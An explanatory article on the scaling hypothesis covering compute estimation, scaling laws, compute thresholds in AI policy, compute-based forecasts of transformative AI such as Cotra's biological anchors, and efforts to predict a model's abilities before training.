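# How belief in the scaling hypothesis shaped AI risk forecasting and policy

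## What the scaling hypothesis says and how policy came to depend on it

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that AI systems become more capable at all kinds of tasks as developers use existing methods to train larger models on more data with more computing power. It grew out of research on language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2020, forecasters have used the hypothesis to estimate when AI might transform the economy, and lawmakers have used it to decide which models to regulate.

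People often confuse the scaling hypothesis with scaling laws, which are narrower and much better established. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. The formula has no term for a model's ability to reason, persuade people or help make weapons. Much of the disagreement over forecasts and rules is about how far scaling laws support the broader hypothesis.

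### Compute and how to estimate it

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step. A training run's compute is the total number of FLOP it uses, whereas chip makers rate their products by speed, in FLOP per second.

To estimate that total for a language model, an outsider needs two numbers. One is the count of parameters (N), the adjustable values inside the model that training sets. The other is the count of tokens (D), the words and word fragments that the model processes in training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the rule that most people still use. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters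 afterwards costs about twice as much, another 4. Training compute is therefore roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Take Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta's Llama Team, 2024) gives the same figure. The rule also works for OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020. For 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, it gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23. Some newer models, called mixture-of-experts models, use only some of their parameters on each token. For these, N is the number of active parameters, as in *ÜberWeb* (2026).

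Anyone who knows the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run can also calculate the total number of operations, without knowing anything about the model. Meta used up to 16,384 chips, each doing about 400 trillion useful operations per second. At that rate, the whole run would take about 67 days.

Strictly, training compute is all the computation used to produce a model, but most published estimates cover less. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, they usually include only the final pre-training run, the long stage in which the model learns from raw text, and leave out test runs and later fine-tuning. Inference compute is the computation used to run the model. One answer takes very little compared with a training run, but all the answers from a popular service can take more in total than training did. Developers and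 users can also get better results from a finished model by using more compute per question, for example by generating several answers and keeping the best, and a training total doesn't reflect this improvement.

### The laws of 2020 and 2022

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is a penalty that grows when the token that actually came was one the model had rated unlikely. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and found that the loss followed power laws:

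$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Each formula holds when the other inputs are plentiful, and the compute formula also assumes that the developer divides the budget well between model size and data. The constants with the subscript c depend on details such as the method of splitting text into tokens, and have no fundamental meaning. The exponents matter more, and they are small. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5 per cent. Ten times the compute lowers it by about 11 per cent, and because returns diminish, halving the loss would take roughly a million times the compute.

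Kaplan and colleagues also concluded from their fits that developers should use most of any new compute to train a bigger model. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger. Developers followed this advice, and by early 2022 they had trained several of the largest models, from GPT-3 to one three times its size, on about 300 billion tokens each.

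The recipe turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, each roughly as the square root of compute. They traced the difference partly to a flaw in the earlier set-up. Kaplan's team had used one fixed schedule for shrinking the learning steps, whatever the length of the run, and this made short runs look worse than they needed to be. Most of its models were also far smaller. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula with three terms:

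$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error added by the model's finite size, and the third is the error added by its finite training. Using more compute only to increase N does not reduce the third term.

DeepMind then tested its finding that parameters and training tokens should grow almost equally as compute increases. It trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 per cent. The researchers acknowledged that they had compared only two large runs. Other teams have since found similar near-equal growth, though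 the best ratio shifts with the quality of the data, according to the review in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024).

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but developers now often exceed it on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they train small models for far longer because small models are cheap to run. Qwen3-8B, for example, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 per parameter. With the same training compute, its developers could have trained a better model by using more parameters and fewer tokens, but it would have cost more to run.

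Both formulas are empirical fits, not laws of nature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes scaling laws as local fits whose slopes vary from one experimental setting to another. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their equations would contradict each other at around 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, because their recipe added data too slowly. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about forty times that much compute, but used a different recipe. It fitted a new scaling law on small runs and increased data slightly faster than model size.

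Gopher and Chinchilla also show why compute alone does not determine how good a model is. Both used the same amount of training compute, but Chinchilla performed better because its training method was better. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a given quantity of training compute produces. Analysts combine the two in a measure called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. If methods have become four times as efficient since 2023, a run of 10^25 FLOP today counts as 4 × 10^25 FLOP of 2023-level effective compute. Unlike a FLOP count, effective compute always involves judgement, because the efficiency gain depends on which measure of performance one picks and there is no agreed way to calculate it.

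### From prediction error to general capability

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that further research was needed on whether a lower loss would bring better performance on tasks that people care about. They also had no solid theory of why the power laws held, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still treats that as an open question.

The best-known attempt to explain why better prediction should lead to broader abilities is Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written in response to GPT-3. Branwen argues that text reflects nearly everything people know, so a model that keeps getting better at predicting it must eventually learn grammar, facts, causation and other people's motives. Learning letter frequencies and spelling removes most of the error early on, and reducing the rest requires understanding. His example is a sentence about a woman called Janelle,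 in which a model must choose between "he" and "she". Always getting such pronouns right, instead of guessing, lowers the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, but any human reader would notice the difference.

The example gives a reason to expect large gains in ability from small drops in loss, but it also means that we cannot tell from the loss which abilities are coming. Branwen conceded this in his own question-and-answer passage, where he wrote that he did not know what a scaled-up successor would learn and knew of nobody who did.

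He distinguished a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. In the strong version, once researchers have an architecture that scales, training larger versions of it produces more sophisticated behaviour. In the weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind at the time, researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece, and compute helps them search. A forecaster who holds the weak version can accept every scaling law and still expect long delays.

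Some people accepted the trend in loss but doubted the rest of the argument for scaling. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you* lays out the enthusiast's case, which starts from the claim that loss will keep falling, but predicts that larger models will not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. That prediction has held up poorly. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent on MMLU, while Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 120 times as much compute, scored 87.3 per cent. But Meta also had better data and did extensive post-training, the later tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions, so the extra compute does not explain the whole rise.

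### How the idea reached government

Once researchers began to accept the scaling hypothesis, acceptance spread quickly. When OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020, many researchers thought it wasteful to train a model over 100 times the size of its predecessor for moderate gains in test scores, as Branwen recalled two years later in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. In his original essay, he described OpenAI as nearly alone in betting on scale and thought it unlikely that many organisations would change course, much less start an arms race. By 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues were describing a race to train ever larger models, and in October 2025 Branwen added a note to the essay conceding that an arms race had, roughly, happened. Governments followed in 2023. On 30 October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which contained the first compute threshold in force anywhere. Developers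 who used more training compute than the threshold had reporting duties. At the AI Safety Summit that began two days later, the British government defined "frontier AI" by comparison with the most advanced models of the day. The European Union adopted its own threshold before President Trump revoked the order on returning to office. These events don't show that Branwen's essay influenced officials, because scholars and AI companies were also arguing for thresholds.

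### Four premises

To get from a curve of falling loss to a date or a legal duty, one needs further premises. There are four, and few uses of the hypothesis need them all:

- Capability: more training compute brings more capability.
- Foresight: forecasters can tell in advance how large the gain will be, or what it will consist of.
- Danger: the largest training runs produce new dangers first.
- Control: few firms can pay for such runs, and outsiders can count the chips.

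The capability premise has the most evidence behind it, at least as a correlation. Heim and Koessler (2024) rely on it in *Training Compute Thresholds* when they argue that training compute is currently the best first filter for finding models that deserve scrutiny, though they call compute an imperfect proxy. One reason is that developers can improve models after pre-training. According to estimates in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, many of these improvements help as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some help more than a twentyfold increase would, at a small fraction of the cost.

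Researchers can predict a model's loss well, its scores on some benchmarks fairly well, and its particular abilities poorly. The Llama Team predicted its largest model's accuracy on a science test in two steps. It extrapolated from compute to the model's error on the test questions, then from that error to accuracy. The forecast spanned four orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly too low. But early, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance then rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Critics attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress.

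The danger premise is weaker than it looks because it covers only general-purpose models. When researchers told MegaSyn, a specialised drug-discovery tool, to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. A FLOP threshold suited to chatbots would miss such a tool. Even for general-purpose models, the premise concerns only who reaches a given ability first. As algorithmic efficiency improves, smaller training runs reach the same abilities, so watching the largest runs gives regulators time to prepare but no permanent protection.

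Compute can be controlled because it is physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points to the thousands of specialised chips in a large training cluster, the electricity they draw and the handful of companies that dominate key steps in making the chips. Keeping someone from getting chips is much easier than keeping them from getting an algorithm. Cost further limits who can train large models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop. But chips keep getting cheaper per FLOP, so a fixed compute threshold covers more firms each year. Compute counts are also inexact, and published totals for Gopher differ by about 5 per cent. That hardly affects a forecast, but it could matter to a company just under a legal threshold.

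| Forecast or rule | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| Date for transformative AI, from trends in compute | Capability, foresight |
| Prediction of what one model will be able to do, before training | Capability, and foresight about particular abilities |
| Duty to report or test above a compute threshold | Capability, danger, control |
| Pause or cap on the largest runs | Capability, danger, control, and enough foresight to justify stopping a run in advance |
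| Tracking or rationing of chips | Capability, control |

People who use compute to forecast when transformative AI will arrive have to assume that capability rises along a path they can extrapolate. A compute threshold that triggers testing makes most sense when that assumption fails. If developers could predict exactly what a model would do, lawmakers could regulate the dangerous abilities directly and would have less need for a FLOP count. Evidence of sudden, unforeseen abilities therefore supports using these thresholds, while casting doubt on compute-based forecasts.

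## Forecasting AI timelines from compute

Forecasters who work from compute ask when a developer will be able to afford a training run large enough to produce transformative AI. They usually define this as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The procedure goes like this:

1. Choose a requirement (R), the training compute that transformative AI would need with the methods of some reference year.
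2. Project how much developers will spend on their largest training run in each later year (S).
3. Project how many FLOP a dollar will buy (P).
4. Project how far algorithmic efficiency will have risen since the reference year (A).
5. Find the first year in which S × P × A, the effective compute of the largest run, reaches R.
6. Repeat the calculation with other values to get a range of dates, and revise it as new data come in.

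Past trends offer some guide to spending, prices and efficiency. There is no past data for estimating R, the compute needed to train a transformative system, because nobody has trained one. Critics have attacked the choice of R more than any other part of the method, but errors in the growth rates have hurt the forecasts more.

### The six biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's, written in 2020 when she was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. In *Biological Anchors*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander guessed that the foundation held most of the money in AI safety, so its view of AI timelines mattered. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) warned readers that her numbers were still in flux and asked them not to circulate key graphs.

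Cotra treated the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough for general intelligence. She then asked how much computation had gone into producing one. Biology has no single answer, so she used six and gave each a weight. The research group Epoch AI summarised them in Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*:

| Anchor | What it assumes training would take | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
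| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A brain's processing power, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
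| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that all six are far too low.

The "horizon" in the three network anchors is the amount of experience, measured at human pace, needed to tell whether a small change to a system has helped. It is very short for a language model, because each predicted word can be checked immediately, but it might be weeks for a system learning to run research projects. Cotra multiplied the computation per second of experience by the horizon length and by the number of training examples, which she took from scaling laws. She called the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

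She also adjusted the raw biological figures. Without adjustment, the lifetime anchor implies a good chance that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, used enough compute to be transformative, so she raised that anchor's compute estimate and gave the anchor little weight. Her model put the chance of transformative AI at about 8 per cent before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

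### One anchor worked through to a date

The medium-horizon anchor has the most weight and requires 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 methods. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and would buy twice as much every 2.5 years. She expected efficiency to double every two to three years, and the example below uses 2.5. From 2025 she had spending double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the largest economy's output, or roughly $200 billion. Suppose the largest run of 2025 costs $1 billion:

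| Year | Spending | FLOP per dollar | Efficiency gain since 2020 | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4× | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6.4 × 10^18 | 64× | 1.3 × 10^31 |
| 2040 | $181 billion | 2.6 × 10^19 | 256× | 1.2 × 10^33 |
| 2045 | $200 billion | 1.0 × 10^20 | 1,024× | 2.1 × 10^34 |
| 2046 | $200 billion | 1.4 × 10^20 | 1,351× | 3.7 × 10^34 |

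Effective compute passes the requirement in the second half of 2045. (This sketch leaves out economic growth and the ceilings that Cotra placed on improvements in chips and algorithms.)

The forecast is more sensitive to the growth rates than to the requirement, R, because an error in a growth rate compounds every year. If R is ten times too high, the correct date is 2041, only four years earlier. If efficiency triples every year from 2020, instead of growing by about a third, the date moves to 2032.

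### What changed Cotra's mind by 2022

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15 to 35 per cent and brought her median forward to 2040. Her main reason, which had little to do with compute, was that she now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. She had previously imagined a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially in science.

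That lower bar also made short training horizons more plausible. Cotra had thought a transformative model would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that it would need long training tasks to gain this ability. A system that speeds up AI research might not need it, since it could learn from the huge amount of existing code. She therefore added an anchor for something close to a language model scaled up to the size of a brain.

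She also revised her projections. She had underestimated FLOP per dollar in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, a difference of about four years in the example above. She had also extended past trends in hardware and software without allowing for the extra research money that profitable AI would attract. Some benchmark scores had also risen faster than forecasters expected.

One piece of evidence pushed the other way, though its effect depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. Cotra based the size of her model on the brain, so the larger datasets that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended meant that training would take more compute. A forecaster who fixes a target loss should conclude the opposite, because their method reaches the same loss with less compute.

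### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, thought the whole method of forecasting AI from compute was unsound. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) criticized a series of forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work. One was by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated the brain's computing power, extended a graph of computer speeds and predicted strong AI around 2010. Computers had become fast enough by about then, but nobody had built strong AI.

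Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on available computing power, on knowledge of how to build minds, and on how much computing power AGI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing power, but they know almost nothing about how much AGI would need. He argues that comparing machines with brains doesn't help, because the two use computation so differently. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He adds that estimates based on the computation evolution used are bound to be too high, because human engineers need far less computation to search for designs, so it makes no sense to centre a probability distribution on them. He also notes that Cotra's median was thirty years away, which fits Platt's law, a half-joking rule that every AI forecast puts AGI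 thirty years ahead.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's estimate was a loose upper limit on the date rather than a precise prediction. By the time anyone could afford to build AGI by brute force, he argued, someone would probably have done so or found a cheaper way. New methods would bring AGI sooner, which was consistent with an upper limit. He thought Platt's law fitted past forecasts poorly, and pointed out that people using Cotra's framework had reached medians ranging from under 15 years to his own 40. He also defended Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020, arguing that if AGI arrived in the next few decades, that forecast would look much better than the common view that AGI was nowhere near.

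The upper limit holds only if scaled-up 2020 methods can reach general intelligence, and Yudkowsky expected the GPT design to level off not far beyond GPT-3. Models have since gone well past that point, which favours Karnofsky, although developers have also changed how they train and run them. Yudkowsky had a stronger case that the forecast date was too late, since few forecasters who expect current methods to succeed now put it as late as 2050.

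### Letting the growth rates change

In Cotra's model, efficiency and chip prices improve at rates fixed in advance. Her colleague Tom Davidson tried to model what drives those improvements in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He kept her range of requirements but made progress depend on research spending, with each further improvement harder to find. He also let AI do a growing share of the research before it could do all of it.

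Davidson mainly wanted to estimate the length of "takeoff", the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that the more capable system would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to train, though he considered anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. He then built up the estimate in stages:

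- At half an order of magnitude a year, crossing a gap of four orders takes eight years.
- A fuller account of human investment, with its bottlenecks, lengthens this to about twelve.
- When AI helps with the research, takeoff shortens to about five years.
- Sampling thousands of combinations of the uncertain inputs gives a median of about three.

The last drop comes partly from cases in which AGI is fairly easy to build. In those cases, the gap between partial and full automation can't be large.

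Davidson's median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than the equivalent figure from Cotra's model, even though he used the same compute requirements. Besides automation, he allowed for larger training budgets and for using vast amounts of inference compute to make up for weaker models. In his companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), he put the chance of a takeoff shorter than three years at about 50 per cent with a median requirement of 10^36 FLOP, and at about 70 per cent with 10^31. He acknowledged that the model leaves out training data and most delays in putting AI to use.

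In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, extrapolated from the growth of effective compute without estimating how much advanced AI would require. He estimated that larger training runs added about half an order of magnitude a year and better algorithms another half, so effective compute grew about tenfold annually. "Unhobbling", his word for changes such as giving models tools or letting them reason at length, added further gains. He judged that the previous four years of such growth had taken models from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a bright secondary-school pupil (GPT-4), and that a similar jump by 2027 could produce AI able to do an AI researcher's job.

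This method is easier to follow than Cotra's and gave a better estimate of growth. Its weakness is that it compares AI progress to stages of schooling. The scaling laws don't imply that another 10,000-fold increase would bring an equal gain in ability, or that a system at a pupil's level would next reach a researcher's.

### How a wrong number shows up

By 2026 there was enough data to check the earlier forecasts. Alexander did so in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using John Crox's review of Davidson's model and figures from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had forecast spending and chip prices fairly accurately. But they had ignored the fact that training runs were getting longer, and had badly underestimated algorithmic efficiency, which rose by about 200 per cent a year instead of the 30 per cent they had assumed. Alexander estimates that they expected effective compute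 to grow 3.6-fold a year overall, and that it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, he got AGI in 2030.

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on the efficiency estimate than on any other part of the model. It rested mainly on a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown, which found that matching AlexNet, a landmark program from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative system because researchers couldn't optimise for it directly. But even the unadjusted figure, a gain of about 1.7 times a year, would have been too low. Later research found that the measured pace varies roughly tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet was an easy one.

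Forecasters can catch a wrong growth rate within a few years by comparing the forecast for each input with what happened. Efficiency is the hardest input to check, and the tripling that Alexander uses could need revision.

A wrong anchor takes longer to expose. If it is too low, developers will eventually pass it without producing transformative AI. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024. If efficiency had tripled every year since 2020, that was equivalent to about 3 × 10^27 FLOP with 2020 methods, or a third of the lifetime anchor's median. Developers would have passed that median after one more year of 10.7-fold growth, and AI has not had an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Some delay between training and impact is normal, but the lifetime anchor now looks too low. At the same growth rate, developers could reach the short-horizon anchor's median of 10^32 FLOP around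 the end of 2028. An anchor that is too high is exposed if transformative AI arrives before developers reach it.

Alexander found that the extreme anchors largely cancel out, so keeping only the anchor that assumes a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's result. He couldn't tell whether this reflected good design or luck.

### From compute to task length

Anchors that take years to test are of little use for updating a forecast, but researchers can now measure the time horizon of each new model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced this measure for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The researchers timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the time people needed. The model's time horizon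 is the task length at which this curve crosses 50 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

Forecasters can estimate a date by picking a task length that would matter and counting the doublings needed to reach it. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses month-long tasks at 80 per cent reliability, the point at which AI might begin to speed up AI research substantially. Assuming that task length doubles every 170 days, he put this about four years away. Four years contain 8.6 such doublings, a 390-fold increase, which implies a starting task length of about 26 minutes if a working month is 167 hours. He had little confidence in extending the trend that far, partly because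 growth in compute would probably slow towards the end of the period.

METR's later figures give a clearer starting point for forecasts but leave the growth rate less certain. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days over the whole series, and gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. Claude Mythos Preview then reached "at least 16 hours", but METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Going from 16 hours to a working month takes about 3.4 doublings, or ten months at the faster rate and 22 at the slower. METR can't determine from its current tests which rate now applies.

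The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this ceiling by combining many benchmarks into one score. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is about 16 points a year, close to Epoch's estimate of 14 or 15 for the trend since 2024. Forecasters can therefore use the index to detect a slowdown, but they can't date AGI from it alone because no one knows what score AGI would get.

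Task length also reflects gains from inference compute. Alexander sees a bend in the METR trend around 2024, when developers began letting models reason at length before answering. He also argues that METR's results rule out Cotra's shortest horizons, since models long ago mastered tasks that take people seconds. That comparison is loose because Cotra's horizon is how long a system goes without feedback during training, while METR measures the length of tasks a finished model can complete. A model trained on short steps might still complete long tasks.

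### AI 2027 and its grading

The forecasters who rely most on task length still use compute. The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's original model used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute that such a system requires. The model kept Cotra's procedure but replaced the biological anchor with a measured one. The August update moved the group's dates slightly earlier.

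The group is best known for *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario, co-written by Alexander, in which AI takes over coding in 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the group's review of the scenario, found that events were running behind it. At the pace seen in 2025, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029, while his colleague Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

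A year of results tests the scenario's early steps better than its late ones. The dates for superintelligence depend on how much AI speeds up AI research, and forecasters have learned less about that speedup from benchmark scores than about how fast the scores grow. The pace of progress can also change again. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher who had expected slightly slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 changed his forecast to decidedly faster progress.

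### Panels that predict different things

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts alongside superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it reported a median date of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, the dates are much earlier. But these forecasts concern different events:

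| Forecast | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Someone can afford to train a transformative model | 2050 |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks | 2043 |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | AI fully automates coding | 2029 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First "weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First "general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

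The experts' median date of 2050 is also conditional on AGI arriving this century, to which they gave an 80 per cent chance. Without that condition, the median would be even later. Metaculus's "weakly general" system has to pass a short list of tests, including an exam and a video game, and could do so without replacing any profession. So a person could consistently accept both the Metaculus date of 2028 and the experts' date of 2050.

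Definitions probably don't explain the whole difference. The Forecasting Research Institute has itself said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. This is a reason to give the panel's date less weight, though excelling in every desk job is far harder than doing well on benchmarks.

### Did belief in scaling shorten timelines?

Growing acceptance of the scaling hypothesis only partly explains why Cotra shortened her timelines. She had already accepted most of it in 2020, when her model gave about an 80 per cent chance that scaling up existing methods would work with a large but not astronomical amount of compute. Two more years in which scaling did not stall made her only modestly more confident.

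Her figures give a rough upper limit on the effect of greater confidence in scaling. Even if her 15 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036 came entirely from the cases in which scaling works, raising her confidence from 80 to 100 per cent would lift that chance only to about 19 per cent. She raised it to 35, so at least four-fifths of the increase must have come from other changes, such as a lower bar for transformative AI and a route to it that needs less compute. Davidson's forecast is ten years earlier because he modelled investment and automation. The 2030 date in Crox's rerun comes from better data on growth.

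Yudkowsky doubted that GPT-style models would scale to AGI, but he still expected AGI sooner than Cotra did because he thought researchers would find a better approach. A forecaster who believed in scaling could therefore expect to wait thirty years for AGI, while one who rejected it could expect a much shorter wait.

The scaling hypothesis gave forecasters a method. Once Cotra assumed that enough compute would produce transformative AI, every new figure on chip prices or efficiency had a definite effect on her forecast date, and most of those figures turned out higher than she had assumed. People who dismissed scaling in 2020 may have changed their minds for a simpler reason, but few of them published probabilities at the time, so the change is harder to measure.

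## Judging before training what a larger model will be able to do

Before a large training run, developers can predict the model's average error well, but they often can't tell which tasks it will be able to do. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that this mismatch matters for policy. They took their main examples from published results. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1 per cent of the time, while the 13-billion version got 8 per cent right and the 175-billion version 80 per cent. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25 per cent, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent and the full model scored 60 per cent.

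Loss can fall smoothly even while a model learns a specific skill quickly, because loss is an average over a vast range of text. Three-digit addition makes up a tiny part of that text, so learning it has little effect on the average. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average temperature is easier to predict than the temperature on a given day.

A large model may have a harmful ability that every smaller model lacks, which gives lawmakers a reason to act before the large model exists. Safety tests on the smaller models could wrongly suggest that the large one is safe. By the time anyone can test the large one, its developer may already be using it, and someone could steal it. But it is also hard to write a good rule in advance, because if officials can't predict which abilities the next training run will produce, they can't say how large a run must be to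 be dangerous or which precautions would help.

A company deciding whether to pay for a training run can infer from the loss curve that a bigger model will be better on average, and Ganguli and colleagues argue that this makes the investment less risky. A biosecurity official has a harder task, because they need to know whether the model will have one particular ability.

### Extrapolating from small runs

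OpenAI tried to predict a particular skill when it trained GPT-4. The general method has five steps:

1. Train a series of small models with the methods planned for the large one.
2. Choose a measure of performance on which even the weakest of them scores above zero.
3. Fit a curve relating that measure to training compute.
4. Extend the curve to the planned compute and record the prediction before seeing the result.
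5. Compare the prediction with the finished model.

In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company described doing this first for loss. It fitted the curve

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

where c is the error that no amount of compute removes. The small models had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without using any partial results, and it proved highly accurate.

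The company then predicted how well GPT-4 would write short programs. HumanEval is a set of programming problems in the language Python, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. From models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted another power law:

$$-\text{average}\left[\ln(\text{pass rate})\right] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

As an invented example, suppose the left-hand side is 3.0 for a model trained with 1/100,000 of the final compute and 1.5 for one trained with 1/1,000. A hundredfold increase in compute halves it, so a further thousandfold increase should reduce it to about 0.53. These values correspond to typical pass rates of 5 and 22 per cent for the small models and a predicted 59 per cent for the large one.

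OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them. It published the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. The other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The method worked partly because OpenAI chose problems that suited it. Every model in the series had to solve every problem at least once, given enough attempts, because nobody can fit this curve to pass rates of zero. The method therefore can't predict abilities that small models lack completely, the kind that worry regulators most.

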